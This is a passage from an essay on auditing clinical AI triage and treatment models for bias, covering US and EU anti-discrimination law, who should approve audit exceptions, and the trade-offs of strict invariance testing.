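This rule has two gaps that matter for auditors. First, housing and income are not on the list of protected characteristics, so a model could rank homeless patients lower without obviously breaking the rule, unless the effect is really about race or disability. Second, the duty to identify risky tools was written with formulas in mind. A language model takes whole notes as input, and it isn't clear whether a sentence that mentions the patient's race counts as an input that "measures" race. A hospital would be safer to assume that it does.

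Hospitals may also get less information from their suppliers. Fenwick, a law firm, reported that a proposed federal rule would remove the requirement for certified health software to come with "model cards" describing its AI tools. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 was much less sweeping than the proposal. Hospitals still have the duties in 92.210, whatever their suppliers have to disclose.

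The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance. A specification like the one described above would help them meet the testing requirement. Public hospitals must also assess a triage system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, including which groups it could harm. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date by up to sixteen months and the second by up to a year, so auditors should check the current dates.

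The Race Equality Directive of 2000, an older European law that covers health care, comes closer to defining a justified difference. It prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court applying this test to the race-free kidney equation would ask whether a hospital could have used cystatin C instead.

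### Who decides

The law leaves most entries open, so someone has to fill them in. Doctors are best placed to judge the factual parts, such as whether a wound heals worse outdoors. They have no special authority on how to weigh a needless referral against a missed depression, and as a group they may share the habits that the audit is supposed to detect. Patients who have slept outside know things that doctors don't, such as that a plan requiring four doses a day at regular times won't work without a watch or a phone. But two patients can't speak for everyone who has been homeless, and patients may want things that would harm others, such as a scan for every headache, which would lengthen the queue.

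Developers know the model best, so they can propose entries, but they should not approve them because they have the most to gain from a lenient list. Hospitals also have a conflict of interest, since a supervised bed costs money, but they can't pass the decision to the developer. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that the health department refused to protect providers merely for using a tool as its maker intended, partly to prevent each side from blaming the other.

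The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced the same problem in how health insurers decide which treatments to pay for. They concluded that reasonable people would never agree on the principles, but that a fair process could still make the decisions legitimate. Such a process requires the insurer to publish its reasons, use only reasons that people seeking fair terms could accept as relevant, allow appeals, and submit to some enforcement of these conditions. For an audit, this suggests that a named person at the hospital should sign the list after the clinicians and patients have reviewed it. Anyone affected should be able to challenge an entry, and new evidence should reopen it. A good process can still produce a bad entry, but outsiders can find it and argue against it.

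### Exceptions as excuses

One objection is that exceptions can excuse bias. A clever developer can find a medical reason for almost any difference, and the reason may be true of some patients. The race factor in the kidney equation was attributed to differences in muscle mass, a plausible explanation that later measurements mostly failed to support.

Writing down the exceptions before the test, each with a direction and a maximum size, prevents the most obvious abuse, which is fitting them to the results. Testing the stated reason for an exception takes more work but is more informative, as in the version of the cellulitis case where the patient already has a bed. Some exceptions should be ruled out whatever the argument for them. Bellibatlu and colleagues allow none for insurance status in pain relief or urgency, because they think an audit should catch differences based on who pays.

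Exceptions can distort a score even if each one is reasonable. FairMedAgent's planned measure counts only the flips where both answers are medically acceptable, to separate unequal treatment from ordinary error. But a model could improve its score by giving more unacceptable answers, since those cases would drop out of the count. FairMedAgent would therefore rank a model only if it is competent, varies its answers and leaves enough borderline cases to count. An auditor who exempts many entries faces a similar problem, and should publish how many entries and cases the exceptions removed.

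None of this protects against an exception that rests on biased records but that everyone accepts in good faith. Twenty years ago, most obstetricians would have approved a childbirth calculator that predicted worse outcomes for Black women. The best safeguard is to give each exception an expiry date, after which somebody has to defend it again with current data.

### Invariance as a penalty on good care

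The opposite objection is that strict invariance penalizes good care. The children's audit may have done this when its rules counted extra caution about danger at home against a model. If hospitals buy the model with the lowest flip rate, developers will have a reason to remove that caution, along with offers of interpreters and questions about cost.

Defenders of strict rules can reply that a simple rule is hard to manipulate, and that preventing many unjustified differences may be worth losing a few justified ones. Whether it is depends on the entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule on sex in 1,000 cases of abdominal pain prevents 30 unjustified downgrades, each doing 1 unit of harm, but also blocks 5 justified upgrades for possible pregnancy outside the womb, each of which would have prevented 20 units. The rule then prevents 30 units of harm and causes 100. For pain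 relief after a fracture, a strict rule on race blocks nothing of value, so it is worth having even if it prevents only a few injustices.

Strict invariance is a good default when nobody can describe a plausible way for the changed detail to affect the right answer, but a poor one when such a way exists and the stakes are high.
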